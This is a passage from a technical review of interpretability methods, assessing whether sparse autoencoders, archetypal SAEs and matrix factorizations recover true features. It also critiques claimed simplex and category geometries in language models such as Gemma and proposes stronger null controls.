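Treating weight vectors as true features is also a problem, because the two can differ. A weight vector measures how strongly a feature is present, whereas an unmixing method estimates the vector that the feature adds to the activation. Suppose two features add (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A weight vector that responds only to the first must point along (0.8, −0.6), and one that responds only to the second must point along (0, 1). Each has a cosine of 0.8 with the feature it measures, so the true dictionary would score only 0.8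 against these weight vectors.

A dictionary made from the two measuring vectors would get a perfect score, but it would represent a pure sample of the first feature as a mixture, with codes of 1.25 and 0.75. The vector (0.8, −0.6) also lies outside the cone of the data, while both true features lie inside it. Moving atoms out of the hull can therefore improve this score while making the dictionary less accurate.

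The starting point may also matter here. A trained classifier tends to group its activations by class, so some centroids are probably close to class directions before the SAE is trained. Scoring both the centroids and a TopK SAE initialized from them would show how much the archetypal training adds.

### Collages with known objects

The most direct test of recovery used images with known contents. Fel and colleagues created twelve datasets with the image generator Midjourney, covering subjects such as gems, birds and watches. Each dataset had 9 to 20 objects, and each image was a collage of four of them. A pretrained image model converted each collage into one vector.

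The researchers trained each method on 2,000 collages and tested it on another 2,000, with the dictionary size set to the true number of objects. For each object, they chose the atom and threshold that best predicted whether the object was present.

| Method | DINOv2 | ResNet50 | SigLIP | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypal SAE | 94.8% | 96.3% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 94.5% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
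| TopK SAE | 81.4% | 81.5% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| Convex nonnegative factorization | 76.5% | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.3% |

Accuracy is a lenient measure here because most objects are absent from most images. Always answering "absent" is right 75% of the time in a dataset with 16 objects and 80% of the time in one with 20. The TopK SAE therefore learned less than its scores suggest, but the archetypal SAEs clearly learned a lot.

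A simple model can explain how they succeed even though every collage contains four objects and there are no pure samples. Suppose the image model averages the contributions of the four objects. The average activation for collages that contain, say, a ruby then combines the ruby's vector with an even mixture of the other gems' vectors. Subtracting the overall average leaves a vector in the ruby's direction. With 16 equally common gems, this vector is one fifth as long as the difference between the ruby's own vector and the overall average. If the data are centred, an atom in the hull can point in that direction.

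This works because the objects are combined at random. If pictures of dogs usually include grass, the average dog picture also contains extra grass, so the resulting direction mixes dog with grass. Natural images have many such correlations.

The collages also avoid the problem of choosing a dictionary's size, because the dictionary has as many atoms as there are objects. No object can take up two atoms without leaving another object out. The result is good evidence that archetypal SAEs can recover a small, known number of ingredients, but it provides little evidence about dictionaries with 32,000 atoms.

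### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Convex nonnegative factorization had the highest stability in the DINOv2 comparison, at 0.933, but of the twelve methods that Fel and colleagues tested on the DINOv2 collages, it was the least accurate. The experiments used different images, but they at least show that high stability in one setting doesn't guarantee recovery in another.

With artificial data, researchers can compare the same dictionaries with each other and with the true features. The scores below are average cosines between paired atoms.

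| Experiment | Dictionary | Agreement between runs | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, 80 features | TopK, 160 atoms | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Song and colleagues, 800 features | TopK, 80 atoms | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Wang and colleagues, 100 features | TopK, 100 atoms | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Wang and colleagues, 100 features | Ordered, 100 atoms | 0.66 | 0.81 |

With 160 atoms for 80 features, the dictionaries found the true features, but their spare atoms differed between runs. The comparison between runs includes these spare atoms because it counts all 160, whereas the comparison with the true features counts only the best 80. Low agreement between runs can therefore result partly from a dictionary that is too large.

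Song and colleagues suggest that agreement between runs can serve as a practical lower limit on agreement with the truth. This held in their experiments but not for the ordinary TopK SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained, so it isn't a general rule.

When two atoms are meant to represent the same feature, disagreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement, because it shows that at least one is wrong. Atoms with a cosine of 0.542 are 57 degrees apart, so at least one must be more than 28 degrees from the true feature, which is a large error. Identical atoms may both be right, but they could also share the same error.

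Training runs may make the same errors because they share a starting point. The training objective could also cause shared errors, since the sparsity penalty may lead every well-trained run to merge "dog" and "retriever" into one atom.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled atoms from many runs, removed near-duplicates and used the most reproducible ones to start new SAEs. After brief further training, these explained almost as much variance as ordinary SAEs. Selecting for stability can therefore work without much loss in reconstruction, but it would not remove errors that recur in every run.

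For these reasons, Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report stability across seeds but present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features.

### Factorizing the neurons of a language model

In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied semi-nonnegative matrix factorization to neuron activations inside the MLP blocks of language models and evaluated it with causal tests. The method fits X ≈ AS, where the coefficients in S must be nonnegative but the features in A can have entries of either sign. This is a conic model, like an SAE, but it has no encoder. The method also sets all but the largest entries of each feature to zero, so each feature involves a limited group of neurons.

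To test a feature, the researchers gave the model the words "I think that" and amplified the feature while the model continued the text. They tried seven strengths in both directions and generated eight continuations for each. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored how clearly the continuations expressed the feature's concept and how fluent they were. The researchers kept the best result for each feature.

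On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the factorization's features steered text better than SAE features in every layer tested. They often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activation for neutral sentences from the average for sentences about the concept. The SAEs included large public ones and ones matched to the factorization in size and training data, so dictionary size alone doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed well with human judgments in a check of 50 examples.

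Shafran and colleagues then found that the features for the seven days of the week shared a core group of neurons, and that each feature also had neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core group raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the scores of most other days.

These results are good evidence that the neuron groups affect what the model writes, but they don't determine how to divide the groups into features. The interventions fit a single "Monday" feature that includes the core neurons, but they also fit the sum of a general "day" feature and a smaller "Monday" feature. The researchers obtained broader features by factorizing the first set again with fewer features, so the level of detail depended partly on the number they chose. Their main tests used fewer than 500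 features, and it isn't yet known whether the method works with thousands.

Another approach uses the model's predictions during the factorization. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) started with images that the classifier ResNet-34 labelled correctly and replaced their activations with reconstructions from an earlier nonnegative factorization method. Accuracy fell to 40% for pictures of trains, so a reconstruction can lose information that the classifier uses. Their method adds a penalty for changing the classifier's predictions, and it kept accuracy at 100% for every class in the same comparison.

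This penalty makes the reconstruction more faithful to the model, but it doesn't make the ingredients identifiable. When two sets of ingredients give the same reconstruction, the classifier makes the same predictions from both, so both sets get the same penalty.

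## Searches for simplices inside language models

Nobody knows in advance which simplices, if any, a language model trained on ordinary text contains, so researchers can't check the results of a search against a known answer. They compare the results with a null control instead. A result is little evidence of a simplex if random or scrambled data produces it too.

### From atoms to simplices

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Matthew Levinson, builds on the finding that small transformers represent beliefs about hidden states as points in a simplex. Levinson looked for similar simplices at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, using a public SAE with 16,384 atoms. The search has four steps:

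1. Sort the atoms into groups that each lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. Levinson did this twice, with 512 groups and with 768.
2. For each token on which a group is active, add up the contributions of that group's atoms and ignore the rest. Fit simplices with two to seven corners to the resulting points.
3. Keep the groups whose fit improves sharply up to three or more corners and only slightly after that.
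4. Test whether a token's position in the simplex helps to predict the next token, and whether moving it changes what the model writes.

The second step fits one part of the activation at a time, so it could in principle find the separate tiles that Fel and colleagues propose in the Minkowski representation hypothesis.

The fitting tool, AANet, is an autoencoder version of archetypal analysis. Its encoder converts each point into weights for the corners, and its decoder rebuilds the point from those weights. Training penalizes negative weights and weights that don't sum to one. *The Polytopal Neural Network* (2026) points out that several nonlinear versions of archetypal analysis impose their structure only through a penalty, so the archetypes are a prior assumption rather than a strict constraint.

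AANet's nonlinear encoder and decoder suit curved data, but they make a good fit weaker evidence that the data form a simplex. A flexible decoder can bend a triangle into a disc, so a model with three corners can fit points that don't form a triangle. The weights also look like probabilities whatever the data are, because training pushes their sum towards one.

Levinson first tried the search on a small transformer trained on five hidden processes at once. The beliefs for three of them form triangles, and those for the other two form discs. Each process matched a different group of atoms, with R² from 0.31 to 0.89, averaging 0.61. For the three triangles, the fit correctly indicated three corners.

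This R² measures how well a linear regression on a group predicts a process's beliefs, so it doesn't show how accurately AANet places its corners. It also comes from the best of many settings, including the choice of six groups for five processes. On Gemma there are no known beliefs to guide such choices.

### Thirteen groups against three

On Gemma, 13 of the 1,280 groups passed the geometric screen in the third step. Eleven looked like triangles and two like tetrahedra, with 4 to 26 atoms each. As a control, Levinson divided the same atoms at random into groups with the same range of sizes, and three of these passed. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, at least 13 of the 16 passing groups would be real only about 1% of the time.

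The real groups therefore pass more often than random ones, but that doesn't mean they are simplices. The first step selects atoms that lie near a common low-dimensional subspace, which random groups lack. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, also found that SAE features that occur together lie much closer together than random geometry would predict. A disc, a loop or a few unrelated directions in a shared subspace could also pass more often than random groups.

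### The tiling artifact

Suppose one atom is active in first-person text, another in second-person text and a third in third-person text, and no two are ever active together. A triangle fits these tokens well because they all lie near its corners, but no token is a mixture. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact, in which each atom just covers a different part of a range of contexts.

To detect it, Levinson chose the 50 vocabulary tokens whose log-probabilities varied most. For each token, one linear model predicted the log-probability from the barycentric coordinates, and separate models predicted it from the strength of each atom alone. A group passed if its coordinates consistently predicted better than the best single atom. Levinson ran the test on samples near the corners and again on samples from the interior. The table shows the five real groups that passed at least once, and the three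 random groups.

| Group | Atoms | Tokens won near the corners | Tokens won in the interior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| 229 | 22 | 100% | 58% |
| 471 | 10 | 0% | 84% |
| 504 | 22 | 0% | 100% |
| 596 | 6 | 98% | 16% |
| Random 138 | 51 | 0% | 0% |
| Random 345 | 47 | 6% | 0% |
| Random 310 | 17 | 22% | 0% |

Levinson writes in the abstract that no random group passed either version, but a table caption mentions one that passed in the interior. The data support the abstract, because the random groups' coordinates won no tokens in the interior.

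Three random groups are too few for a strong comparison. If passing had nothing to do with whether a group was real, all five passing groups would still come from the 13 real ones about 29% of the time. The random groups that reached this stage were also larger than most of the real ones. The coordinates have to outperform the best single atom in their group, which is harder in a group of 51 atoms than in a group of six.

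The reported p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁵, are much weaker evidence than they appear. With 50 tokens, the test gives a value that small whenever the coordinates do better on all 50. But the 50 comparisons aren't independent, because they use the same coordinates and passages.

Passing also doesn't rule out tiling, because the coordinates can predict better than any single atom even when no token is a mixture. Suppose the three atoms in the example are active equally often, and a certain word has a log-probability of −1, −2 or −3 depending on which one is active. The coordinates identify the context exactly, so they predict the log-probability with an R² of 1. A single atom can separate only one context from the other two, so its R² is at most 0.75.

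The coordinates outperform a single atom because a position in a triangle takes two numbers, while an atom's strength is only one. A fairer comparison would use the best pair of atoms. The problem is worst near the corners, where the coordinates do little more than identify the nearest corner. The interior test is more informative, but two atoms that vary independently could still outperform either one alone.

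Differences in strength can create a triangle too. Suppose two atoms each have a strength between 0 and 10, and the two strengths never total more than 10. Their contributions fill a triangle with one corner at each atom's maximum and the third at zero. The two atoms are ordinary features of a conic model, and the third corner means that both are weak.

Group 229, one of the two that passed both versions, may be an example of this. A single atom supplies essentially all the activity at two of its three corners, so those corners can differ little except in that atom's strength. Levinson labels one simple sentence structure and the other complex structure. The coordinates may have outperformed the rival model because AANet's encoder can respond nonlinearly to the atom's strength, while the rival model could use it only linearly.

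### Steering towards a corner

Levinson also pushed Gemma's activations towards each corner and examined the text it then generated. One language model wrote a description of each corner from sample texts, and another judged whether the new text matched the target corner's description. The test covered only the eight of the 13 groups whose corners were easy enough to recognize from their descriptions.

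Each group's score is the best result from nine combinations of steering strength and duration. The real groups scored between 0.118 and 0.419, and the random ones between 0.150 and 0.358, so steering alone doesn't distinguish them. Comparing the next-token predictions at different corners didn't distinguish them either. The predictions differed more between corners than within them for every group, real or random, and eight of the real groups scored below all three random groups.

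Of the eight groups tested for steering, group 596 scored highest and was the only one that also passed the prediction test. Levinson considers this agreement the strongest functional evidence in the study. However, the other four groups that passed the prediction test were not tested for steering, and a group picked at random from the eight would have had a one in eight chance of scoring highest.

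The composition of group 596 suggests tiling. A different atom supplies 97–100% of the activity at each corner. The coordinates also lose their advantage in the interior, where their average R² is −0.003, compared with 0.093 for the best single atom.

Levinson interprets the corners as third-person, first-person and second-person text. But automatically generated descriptions of the three main atoms mention code, charitable organisations and conversational phrases. The judge could hardly ever recognize text from the second-person corner, although that corner had 78% of the near-corner samples. Levinson calls this corner a phantom vertex and attributes the steering effect to the other two, which form a line segment no different from an ordinary feature.

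Group 181 is a better candidate for a real mixture. Its coordinates beat the best atom on all 50 tokens in both versions, with an average R² of 0.235 against 0.160 in the interior. But its corners have no consistent description, and Levinson acknowledges that its 26 atoms may combine several overlapping distinctions instead of forming one simplex. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and argues that confirming them would require datasets where each text's correct position is known.

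### Categories of words as corners

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) searched a model's stored weights instead. They studied the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B, which has one for each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, in 2,048 dimensions. In its last step, a language model compares its final activation with each of these vectors and turns the results into probabilities.

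They first whiten the vectors by subtracting the average and rescaling so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. They then look for a vector for each category. For example, adding the "mammal" vector to the final activation should make mammal words more likely without changing the relative odds of "dog" and "cat". They prove that if such a vector exists, every mammal word has the same inner product with it, and every other word has an inner product of zero once the origin is chosen suitably.

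Park and colleagues define the representation of a set of categories, such as mammals, birds and fish, as the convex hull of the category vectors. They prove that the hull is a simplex if the model can give the categories any combination of probabilities. In their plots, the words for mammals, birds and fish gather around the corners of a triangle.

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites research on neural collapse, which gives an independent reason to expect such corners. In neural collapse, the final layer of a classifier gathers the examples of each class at one corner of a simplex. Later work extended this to language models by treating next-token prediction as classification. Unmixing also assumes that an activation inside the network is a mixture of the corners, which neither argument implies.

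### Nonsense categories form simplices too

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with meaningless categories and got the same kind of picture. An earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, gives examples of these categories, each with about 100 unrelated words. One includes "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". The same shapes also appeared when the researchers replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones.

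The simplex itself is no surprise. In 2,048 dimensions, up to 2,049 randomly placed points form a simplex with probability 1.

High dimensionality also explains the more impressive-looking result, that words gather at the corners. Suppose each whitened word vector is random, with 2,048 independent coordinates of variance 1, so its squared length is about 2,048. If a category's corner is the average of 100 such vectors, the corner's squared length is about 2,048/100, or 20.5.

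Each of the 100 words makes up one hundredth of the average, so its inner product with the corner is also about 20.5, while any other word's is about zero. After dividing by the corner's squared length, the listed words lie around 1 and all other words around 0, with a typical scatter of √(100/2,048), or 0.22. Any list of 100 words therefore gathers at its own corner, because the corner is computed from those words. Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate than an average, but it depends on the listed words in the same way.

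### Words that the corner has not seen

The calculation also suggests a better test, which is to place the corner using some of a category's words and then project the rest. The projections should lie around 1 for a real category and around 0 for a random one.

Replying to the criticism, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described new ones. Park and colleagues took 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. Along this vector, the held-out words lay close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words fell to about 0.

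This is good evidence that words in a category share a component. It isn't additional evidence for simplices, because a few distinct vectors would form one anyway. The plots of the triangle and tetrahedron still use all the words to place the corners, with no shuffled version for comparison. In reply, Park presents the simplex mainly as a consequence of giving each category a vector with a definite length, and concedes that the words are somewhat scattered around the corners.

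The reply also corrects the claim by Golechha and colleagues that even opposites such as joy and sadness looked perpendicular. Park pointed out that their plot didn't use an estimated vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated from the critics' own word lists, their cosine was 0.22. Two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the joy and sadness vectors share a substantial component.

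Passing a random control doesn't explain why a structure exists. Park and colleagues also found that the difference between the vectors for a specific category and its parent, such as "bird" and "animal", is nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector. This held when they split the words into training and held-out sets, but not in the shuffled control. They attribute it to how the vectors function, since making animal words more likely shouldn't change the odds between birds and mammals.

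Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation. Words occur near each other less often the farther apart they are in WordNet, with a roughly exponential decline. An artificial set of vectors built only from this rule reproduced the near-perpendicular pattern. Related predictions about how broad categories split into narrower ones held for both Gemma's vectors and those from word2vec, a much simpler method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence. The hierarchical geometry is therefore real, but it need not come from a special mechanism for categories.

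### A control that differs in one respect

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used a much closer control. Gemma-2-2B generated 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight SAE atoms at each token. The eight atoms were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active atom changed to one of its two neighbours. The text looked natural, but Jerpelea knew which atom was active at every token and could calculate the ideal beliefs about this hidden state, which lie in a simplex with eight corners.

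Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on these documents and used regression to read the ideal beliefs from its activations, with an R² of 0.49. A control transformer was trained on text with the same eight atoms but without the ring, so each change could lead to any of the other seven. It scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the 0.49 therefore reflects what the first transformer learned about the eight states themselves, and only about 0.08 can reflect what it learned about how they follow one another. Another control, trained on text with no hidden variable, scored low, so a comparison with that control alone would not have shown how little of the score depends on the order of the states.

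Another check showed that the ring order of some averages was misleading. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each of the eight states, and the averages lay in ring order. This could happen even if the model hadn't arranged the states in a ring, because an activation just after a change still contains traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour. These traces pull the averages of neighbouring states together.

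Jerpelea therefore kept only the tokens before the first change in each document. The ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation, but a weaker one remained in other directions. A circular pattern in the correct order explained 38% of the variation among the averages, compared with about 29% expected for randomly placed averages. The correct order also fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, but it did not fit best in either control transformer.

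### Testing a candidate simplex

Levinson's groups could be tested against a similarly close control. Researchers could keep a group's atoms and shuffle each atom's strengths among the tokens on which the group is active. Each scrambled copy would match the original in size, subspace and how often each atom is active, and would differ only in how the strengths combine. Running the same screen on a hundred copies of each group would show how often they pass by chance, and would remove the difference in size between real and random groups.

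Tiling could also score above this control, because atoms that exclude one another combine in a non-random way. Interior points can distinguish tiling from mixture if the theory predicts what happens there. When a simplex encodes beliefs about hidden states, the next-token probabilities at the corners should mix in the same proportions as the beliefs. If a word has a probability of 10% at one corner and 0.1% at another, its probability halfway between them should be about 5%, other things being equal. Levinson's linear models of log-probability would instead predict 1%.

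The same prediction makes steering more informative. Pushing an activation towards a corner tests only one direction, and an ordinary feature can pass that test. Moving the activation to the midpoint and finding a probability near 5% would be much more specific evidence of a mixture, though it wouldn't distinguish the true triangle from an inflated one.

Researchers should also be able to recover the same corners from new data. They could repeat the fit on different text, as Park and colleagues did with held-out words, and then with an SAE trained from another starting point. The second test is harder because two SAEs may share fewer than half of their atoms. Levinson already ran each AANet fit from five random starts, so comparing the corners from those runs would be an easy first check.
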